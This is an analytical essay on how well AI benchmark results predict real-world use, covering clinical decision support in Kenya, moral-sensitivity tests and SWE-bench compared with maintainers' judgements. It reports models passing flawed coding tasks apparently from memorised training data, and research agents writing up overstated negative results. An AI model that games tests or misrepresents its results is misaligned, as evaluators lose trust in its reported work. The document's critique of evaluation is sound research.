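The best evidence that good test results carry over comes from Kenya. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult into its electronic records to check clinicians' notes during visits and warn them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

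OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, published the study with Penda, so both had an interest in a good result. The improvement also depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and encouraging them to use it. Abaluck and colleagues point out that the assessment relied on a later review of records, which omit anything a clinician failed to notice or write down.

A later randomised trial of the same tool is stronger evidence. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. According to Michigan Public (2026), the tool ran on GPT-4o, which was one of the models that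 had failed to help the British public.

Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds that they would judge the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The visits involved real patients and working clinicians, so the result is evidence that a model's medical knowledge can be useful outside a test. The tool helped clinical officers more than a chatbot helped the public, perhaps because the officers can describe a case in medical terms and the tool reads their notes without waiting for a question.

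The trial's main outcome, however, was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but it could have missed a worthwhile one. Failures were so rare that detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

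Other measures that did not depend on an expert's opinion of the notes also changed little. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure. As in Nigeria, the notes improved more than anything else the researchers measured.

In Kenya, though, the advice seems to have been good. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, and rated the model's output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of the cases. A model with a better benchmark score would do little more for these patients, because the advice was already mostly right.

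Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines a published test in which a consumer health chatbot recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure represents 33 failures out of 64, from four written cases with 16 variants each. Sixteen versions of one asthma attack are much weaker evidence than sixteen different emergencies. The paper also argues that the test's format contributes to the failures, and re-runs the cases on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, changing one factor at a time.

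No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with the British public and models from 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. Users might benefit because a model that asked about the missing symptoms would recover some of the answers lost in conversation, and one that gave a single clear recommendation would leave them less room to choose badly. A new trial would need new scenarios, because the old ones are public and may be in the models' training data. Participants would be cheap by comparison, since the original study paid them £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

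## Moral judgement on tidy cases and cluttered ones

Researchers usually test a model's moral judgement with vignettes, which are short written cases that end in a question. As with the doctors' symptom scenarios, the person who writes the case has already decided which facts matter. A typical vignette might read like this:

> Maya works in a care home. She discovers that her colleague Tom has been stealing from Mrs Evans, a resident with dementia. Should Maya report Tom, who will lose his job, or keep quiet to protect their friendship?

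A real care worker would probably come across the problem in a less orderly way:

> Tom was driving Maya home after a late shift at the care home. It was raining, and he was complaining about his new phone. He stopped at a cash machine and came back with £60 and a bank card in the name of Mrs Evans, one of the residents. At supper Mrs Evans had called Maya by her sister's name and asked, for the second time that week, where her purse was. What should Maya do?

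*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers of vignettes highlight the moral features in advance. The writers leave out details with no moral importance, such as rain or a phone. They use words like "stealing", which already contain a judgement, and they frame the case as a choice between two options. Readers also expect a writer to mention only what matters, so every fact that remains looks important.

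The two versions also differ in what Maya knows. In the first, she knows that Tom is a thief, but in the second, Mrs Evans may have asked him to take out some money and then forgotten. "Report him" is a good answer to the first version, but for the second, a careful adviser would tell Maya to find out whether anyone had given Tom permission to use the card.

The first version hardly tests moral sensitivity, which is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Most published tests have the same limit. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. By their assessment, only one gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract the moral details. They compare the usual method to doing 99% of the work for the model and marking it on the last 1%. Nobody has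 measured the real share, but they are right that the method does too much of the work for the model. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, which is the main thing Maya needs to realise.

### Twelve published cases and twelve new ones

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether tidy cases make the models look better than they are. In both, six language models and 22 members of the public advised the characters in 12 vignettes. For each vignette, they listed up to five relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, and gave reasons for each. They then recommended an action and named any further information that might matter.

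Nearly 600 other people judged the answers in each experiment. Each judge saw two answers to the same vignette and chose the better one on five questions, such as which answer best identified the morally important features. Kilov and colleagues converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

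Here β is each competitor's score, and the public's answers have a score of 0. A model with β = 0 would win half its comparisons with the public, one with β = 0.33 would win about 58%, and one with β = −0.35 about 41%.

The first 12 vignettes came from published data sets. One was the well-known case of Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife. Four of the six models scored significantly higher than the public at identifying what mattered, and GPT-4o scored highest at 0.33. No model scored significantly lower than the public on any of the five questions.

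The other 12 vignettes were new. Kilov and colleagues took stories from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o rewrite them in neutral language with irrelevant details, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to pick the best. In one, a volunteer named Ethan visits a home to check whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The irrelevant details include the recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height. The story also includes three thin children in worn-out clothes who try to hug him, and their welfare may matter more than whether the home suits the cat.

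On these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (β = −0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14) scored significantly lower than the public at identifying what mattered. The other three models did about as well as the public. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features, but no model differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may overestimate models' moral reasoning because they remove the need to find what is relevant. This is plausible, but their experiments can't show that clutter caused the reversal, because the wording and the stories changed as well. The models may also have seen the published cases in training, but they could not have seen the new ones. The new cases may also have been harder to follow, and *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that models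 match human judgements better on scenarios that people find clear.

The standard of comparison also changed, because different people answered the new cases. A model could have done worse against them because their answers were better. Kilov and colleagues collected several human answers to each vignette and kept the best, choosing the most persuasive when several were good enough. The models were therefore compared with good answers from the public rather than typical ones, which makes their success on the published cases more impressive and their failure on the new ones less damning.

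Professional philosophers also answered the new vignettes, and the judges rated their answers no higher than the public's on any question. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday problems, or perhaps the judges could not recognise a better answer. Agreement among the judges was modest. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority in each comparison of the new cases, compared with the roughly 64% expected if eight or nine people tossed coins.

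All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the experiments are poor evidence about current models. Their method is still useful because it tests what a model identifies as relevant before testing what it concludes.

### Irrelevant text before a choice

An experiment is easier to interpret if the moral case stays the same and only the surrounding text changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The paper borrows the idea from psychology, where some experiments have found that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute whether those experiments were sound.

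Shaw and colleagues adapted 30 short passages from a database of emotional stories. A pleasant one describes a quiet breakfast with a newspaper, a neutral one describes brushing out a party hairstyle, and an unpleasant one describes a drunk man grabbing your sleeve at a station. They put each passage before a moral case, with the word "Later" in between, and asked the model to choose one of two actions.

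In 687 of the cases, one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. For each case, Shaw and colleagues took the probabilities the model gave to the two answers and calculated the share that went to the action that followed the moral rule. The table shows the average share for these clear-cut cases, in percent.

| Model | No added text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
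|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The paper's headline finding, a shift of more than 30%, comes from Llama, a small model with about three billion parameters, though the averages in the table put the drop at just under 30 percentage points. More than two-thirds of that drop also occurred with neutral text, so emotion explains only part of it. Llama seems to have had trouble with almost any story placed before the question. Qwen is a better example of an emotional effect, because neutral text did not lower its score and unpleasant text lowered it by 12 points.

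GPT-4.1 was much steadier. Unpleasant text raised its probability of choosing the wrong action from about 0.2% to 1.3%, which is roughly seven times as high but still a small risk. In the harder cases, where each action broke some moral rule, unpleasant text had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 compared with no text.

Its results were also less consistent across tasks. Shaw and colleagues asked the models to judge other people's everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong. GPT-4.1 gave "wrong" a probability of 29% with no added text, 33% after unpleasant text and 35% after neutral text. A theory that unpleasant text makes models harsher does not explain why neutral text had the larger effect.

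Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and for two of them it increased it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one chain of reasoning, Qwen considered that a character who had just dealt with a messy roommate might be in a bad mood. The model may therefore have been predicting what a person in the story would do, not deciding what was right. This reading fits the prompt, which tells a story about "you" and asks what "you" would do.

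In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to small changes that left the story the same, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this sensitivity undermines earlier conclusions about language models' moral judgements.

### A thousand cases and eight newer models

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the 2025 experiments, reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They introduce MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 vignettes that GPT-5.4 wrote to cover many kinds of moral concern, from family disputes to the treatment of outsiders. They tested eight models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

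Each model saw every vignette in a clean version and five cluttered ones. Three cluttered versions added a passage from Shaw and colleagues (one unpleasant, one neutral and one pleasant). The fourth added irrelevant details to the vignette itself, and the fifth put an unrelated chat before it. The models only had to list all the morally relevant features they could find, not make a decision.

The researchers then measured how similar the lists were. They used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two features is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each feature on one list, the researchers found the closest match on the other, then averaged these best matches:

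similarity = average over features i of [ max over features j of cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) ]

Comparing each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated vignettes gave each model its own threshold for a bad score, from 0.57 to 0.69, with an average of 0.61. Clean and cluttered versions of the same vignette scored much higher, averaging 0.80 to 0.86 depending on the model. Every model stayed above its own threshold in every condition, by at least about 0.16.

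The researchers also tested an older model with half a billion parameters, and several of its scores fell close to the threshold or below it. The measure can therefore detect a model that loses track of the case. It is much less clear that it can detect a model that overlooks one important fact. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean version of Ethan's case, finds nine in the cluttered version, and misses the tenth, which could be the children. If the nine match at 0.87 and the closest match for the missing one is 0.61, the average is still 0.84.

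The threshold is also easy to meet, because two lists need only resemble each other more than lists about unrelated problems do. A better comparison would be the similarity between two lists that the same model made for the same clean vignette. If that were also about 0.85, clutter would have made no measurable difference, but if it were 0.95, clutter would have changed the lists quite a lot. The researchers collected three responses to each version but pooled them before comparing, and they do not report this similarity.

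In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and type of clutter, clutter made a statistically significant difference to the number of features the model listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing the same content into more or fewer items, but they accept that some of these changes may reflect moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

### How the results fit together

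Differences between the models tested may explain why the three studies seem to disagree about whether clutter affects moral judgement. The models in MORPH-1K are newer and were run with a high level of reasoning. Shaw and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the effect of irrelevant text, and that the strongest of their four models was hardly affected in clear-cut cases. Size alone is a weaker explanation, since larger models were sometimes more sensitive to irrelevant text than smaller ones in the same family.

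The studies also measured different things. Llama had to give its choice as a single letter, while the models in MORPH-1K listed features. A model could list the right features and still choose badly. MORPH-1K used the same emotional passages as Shaw and colleagues but had no questions about what Maya or anyone else should do, so it can't show whether the newer models' choices were equally stable.

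The 2025 experiments compared models with people, whereas MORPH-1K compares each model with itself across two versions of a vignette, so a model that misses the same important feature in both will look perfectly stable. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier studies for evidence that models notice the right features in clean cases, and those studies mostly tested older models on other vignettes.

My reading of the evidence would be too neat if it treated MORPH-1K as a refutation of the 2025 result.

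Current models, given time to reason, probably handle irrelevant text much better than the small models did. A direct test would give the same models tidy and cluttered versions of each case and ask for both a list and a decision.

### Staying the same and changing

Even if clutter never affects a model's answers, the model has shown only half of what competence requires. It must also change its answer when a relevant fact changes enough to matter. If the evening had been dry and Tom's phone had been old, Maya should still do the same thing. But if the manager had asked Tom at lunchtime, in front of Maya, to use Mrs Evans's card to withdraw £60 for her, Maya would no longer have a reason to suspect him.

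Kilov and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of MORPH-1K that stability is "necessary but not sufficient" for moral sensitivity. A model that gave the same generic list for every vignette would get a perfect score for stability. An adviser that always told Maya to raise the matter with her manager would also be stable when details such as the weather changed, but it would give her the same advice even if her colleague was running an errand for that manager.

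A test that only adds relevant facts would miss the opposite failure, because it would reward an adviser that changes its mind whenever anyone adds anything. To catch both failures, a tester can add a third version to the paired cases suggested for the fraud flag, so that each case has an original, an irrelevant change and a relevant change. The model gets credit only if all three answers are right. Scoring the two kinds of change separately would also show which mistake a model tends to make.

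A system can do well on one half and poorly on the other. In Li and colleagues' customer service test, systems that read the edited records perfectly often failed to change their action. That test was about policies rather than moral dilemmas, but nothing about moral dilemmas makes the problem less likely.

Some remedies for clutter could even make a model less responsive. Shaw and colleagues suggest cutting prompts down to the core facts of the case before the model decides. This would remove the rain and the phone, but whoever makes the cuts must recognise the manager's lunchtime request as a core fact.

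### Testing for the right reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is a stricter standard than being reliably right, since a system could in principle give the right answer every time for the wrong reasons.

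The stricter standard is meant to help predict what a model will do in cases nobody has tested. A model that recommends reporting Tom because he used a resident's card without permission should change its advice when told that he had permission, but one that has only learned to associate care homes and missing purses with abuse may not. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, the authors want this kind of evidence before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as allocating transplant organs.

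The roadmap identifies three difficulties. A model may imitate moral reasoning without using it to reach its answer. Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. People in different societies also hold different moral views. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial evaluations, which are designed to make a model fail, with confirmatory ones, which are designed to find evidence of competence. In Maya's case, an adversarial test might add an upsetting story that has nothing to do with Tom. A confirmatory test might add the manager's request and check that the advice changes because of it.

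Snoswell and colleagues want to replace edited cases with the information that an adviser or agent would have, such as an AI agent's log of its own actions or a long recording that nobody has trimmed to the important moment. Such material would test whether a model notices a moral problem without being told to look for one. MORPH-1K does not test this, because asking for "morally relevant features" tells the model that there are some to find.

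Unedited material takes a lot of work to mark, because someone has to go through all of it to establish what the model should have noticed. A week of records from a care home might contain one sign of theft among thousands of ordinary entries. A model that flagged every entry would find it, so testers would also have to count false alarms.

Snoswell and colleagues also say they would expect a reasonable agent to give verdicts within an acceptable range, be able to justify them with adequate reasons, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Treating similar cases alike covers stability, and 28 of the 69 papers tested some form of consistency. The list only implies that the agent should respond to relevant changes, although an agent that ignored the manager's request would soon give a verdict outside the acceptable range.

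The requirement about reasons suggests a way to test both halves at once. About half of the surveyed papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the verdicts were really based on those justifications. A tester could check by changing the fact the model cites. If the model says Maya should speak up because nobody gave Tom permission, the next version gives him permission. If it says the weather is irrelevant, the next version changes the weather. If the verdict stayed the same after Tom was given permission, that would not prove the stated reason was false, because a model may have several sufficient reasons. But if this happened repeatedly, the stated reasons would be a poor guide to what the model will do.

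### When reasonable people disagree

All of these tests require someone to decide which answers are acceptable. William Isaac, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* paper, points out in *Google DeepMind wants to know if chatbots are just virtue signaling* that coding and mathematics have clear answers that a tester can check, whereas moral questions often don't. Yet 52 of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey compared models' judgements with reference answers, often from paid volunteers or experts.

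A majority vote does not solve the problem because, as Snoswell and colleagues warn, combined judgements can be inconsistent even when each person's views make sense. Suppose three carers agree that Maya should report Tom only if he lacked permission and the sum is large enough to matter. The first thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks he lacked permission but the sum is too small, and the third thinks the sum is large enough but he probably had permission. A majority accepts each condition, but two of the three oppose reporting him. An answer key that recorded the majority view on every question would contradict itself.

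Marking a model's reasoning instead of its verdict helps, but it creates a similar difficulty, because a model can lose marks for a sensible argument that the people writing the criteria did not think of. *MoReBench* (2025), which has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 human-written criteria, reported surprising shortcomings in leading models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines the results and attributes part of the poor performance to the wording and coverage of the criteria. It concludes that current models can identify and weigh moral considerations in structured dilemmas, but it does not extend this to messier settings where they must work out for themselves what matters.

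Testers can avoid some disagreements about the right verdict by asking which way a new fact should shift it. One carer may think Maya should go straight to the manager, and another that she should talk to Tom first. Both can agree that the case for reporting him is weaker if he had permission. A model that became more willing to report him after learning he had permission would be wrong on either view.

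People's values can also be part of the relevant context. If the care home requires staff to report any suspicion on the same day, an adviser working for it should take that rule into account. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to adapt to such values "steerability", and only 13 of the papers tested it. They want it to have limits, so that an adviser can follow a strict or lenient reporting policy but will not help Tom hide a theft.

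People sometimes disagree about the direction of a change too, and may even disagree about whether a fact is relevant. In one MORPH-1K vignette, Anika's family meets every New Year to share out the care of its elderly members. She would rather pay an agency, partly because the same women always end up doing the work. The cluttered version adds a ticking clock and creaking chairs, which clearly don't matter, and the fact that Anika is a nurse. Her relatives might well think that her job affects how much care she should provide, and she might reply that her job is why she needs a rest. A model that added her job to its list of relevant features would get a lower similarity score.

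## Coding and research tasks compared with accepted work

Context-free tests should suit software better than medicine or morality, because a computer can run a program and check what it does. Test items can also come from real work, since thousands of projects publish their code along with the history of every change. Researchers can therefore compare a test's result on a piece of code with the judgment of the people who run the project.

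### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In such projects, anyone can report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change to the code (a "pull request"). The project's maintainers review each pull request and decide whether to merge it into the software. Every SWE-bench task comes from an issue that a merged pull request fixed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change, or patch. A program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes before and after the original fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if all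 of them pass. In 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to check 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The tests check only how the code behaves. Maintainers also want readable, documented code that follows the project's style and makes no unnecessary changes. But first they have to decide whether they want the change at all. A new feature may be useful to the person who asked for it but not worth maintaining for ten years.

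SWE-bench doesn't test whether a model can decide if a requested change should be made, because all its tasks come from changes that maintainers merged. A model that builds whatever anyone asks for loses no marks for doing so.

### What maintainers thought of the patches

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared automatic scores with a reviewer's judgement. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 issues from two large projects. One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

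METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not properly resolve its issue. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four. The issues and the projects' standards were public, so the agent did not fail for lack of private information. But four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

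METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They did not know which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this inconsistency.

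After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score. The published averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR calculated its error bars as if the 68% were exact, so they understate the uncertainty in the gap. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

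METR also estimated each model's time horizon, meaning the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
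| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length, and a difference between two and four minutes probably means little. Still, GPT-5 ranks second on the tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. The tests correctly identified the best of the five models, but their ranking of the other four would have misled someone choosing among them.

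A rising test score could also mislead. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. Clearer instructions, which a company can easily supply, might have fixed many of the style problems. In other ways the comparison favored the models, since METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested is about a year old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

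### Faulty tests and missing context

Some of the disagreement between tests and maintainers comes from errors in the tests, not from context. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the programmer solved the problem. One task was to make a tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it expects. The tests tried to load a function named "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description left out. For example, one task came from a pull request that fixed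 three problems, and its description covered only one of them, but the tests checked for all three.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number 82, about 16% of the 500. If the other 418 were all sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

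Models could still pass flawed tasks if the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting that wasn't mentioned in the issue, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

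OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. A forum user's audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, but OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete solution can pass.

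The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 of its 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises the minimum to 105. Weak tests, memory of the original code and lucky guesses about hidden requirements could all have contributed to these passes.

A faulty test gives the wrong mark for the task as stated. When context is missing, the mark may be right, but the task differs from the decision someone has to make in practice. Fixing one of these defects does not fix the other. If OpenAI rewrote the type-hint test to accept any function name, more correct patches would pass, but the score would still not show whether a maintainer would want them. A model that knew all about the project's style could still fail a test that required a function name nobody had mentioned.

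METR's 24-point gap includes two kinds of flaws in patches that passed the tests. Maintainers found that some patches didn't solve the problem, which better tests could have caught. They also objected to code that was hard to read, which the tests weren't meant to measure. The boundary isn't always clear, because a requirement missing from the issue may be obvious from the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewers were right to try not to count such tasks as broken, since looking at the surrounding code is part of a programmer's job.

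### Code at work

Developers' output rose at a company that adopted these models, which suggests that the benchmarks measure something useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

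AI probably caused only part of that rise, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The average effect of adoption was smaller, ranging from about 14% to 42% depending on the method.

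The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra work does not seem to have come from splitting changes into smaller pieces. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. The share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that AI-written code can be useful in a real company, at least where developers choose what to ask for and can correct the result.

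The merge rate is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before, because the company also changed how it checked the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues therefore conclude that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality. Reversals and quick bug fixes are better signs, but they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

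Human review of code has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted work and to 46% for the rest. If maintainers everywhere read code less closely, acceptance will become a less reliable check on benchmarks.

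Acceptance also depends on which tasks people give the AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, and suggests that agents may have received smaller, better-defined tasks. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

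The benefit was mostly in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so missing context may be part of the reason. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. An earlier METR trial found that experienced developers on established open-source projects worked 19% slower with AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

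Doubling the number of merged pull requests may not double the amount of useful work. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. The company's spending per pull request on its main AI coding tool also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

### Two unpublished research questions

Research, like coding, includes some work that a program can check and some that it can't. Many benchmarks of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as a model's training speed, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether that number is worth improving. Agents have beaten human experts on some of these benchmarks.

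*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this other kind of decision. It gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to the web and to hardware for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

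The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human organisers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

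Both papers failed anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to their own first attempts. The worst decisions came afterwards:

- **When to give up on an idea.** The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, mostly by testing them on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector was possible, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".
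- **When to stop exploring.** The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- **What to do about criticism.** AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims, and never started again with a better design.
- **When to stop work.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers.

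The right choice in each case depended on the situation. A failed experiment may be a good reason to abandon an idea if the experiment was large, but not if it used a few hand-picked examples. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any time and often did, but they made poor use of what they found. Li and colleagues saw something similar in customer service, where models read a changed record correctly and then acted as if nothing had changed.

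Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent clearly improved on the earlier attempt by finding a suitable real-world data set. However, it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with too little going to the experiments that mattered, and it made most of the same mistakes as before.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Some of the study's researchers disclose that they already doubted AI would soon improve itself without human help. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. No human team tried the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how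 much the time limit contributed to the failure. The scores were so low, though, that a slightly kinder grader would probably still have rejected both papers.

### What the scores predicted

Benchmark scores were a reasonable guide to whether a model could turn a clear request into working code. The developers' extra output and the engineering in the research experiment both support this. Kirgis and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a similar agent built and published an iPhone app by itself. But a score is a poor estimate of how often the code will work, because some tests reject correct answers and others accept incomplete ones.

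The scores were less useful for predicting whether a patch would meet a project's standards, though better instructions and a second attempt might close much of that gap. They were almost no help in judging whether a change was worth making or a line of research worth continuing, because those questions had been settled before the model saw the tasks.

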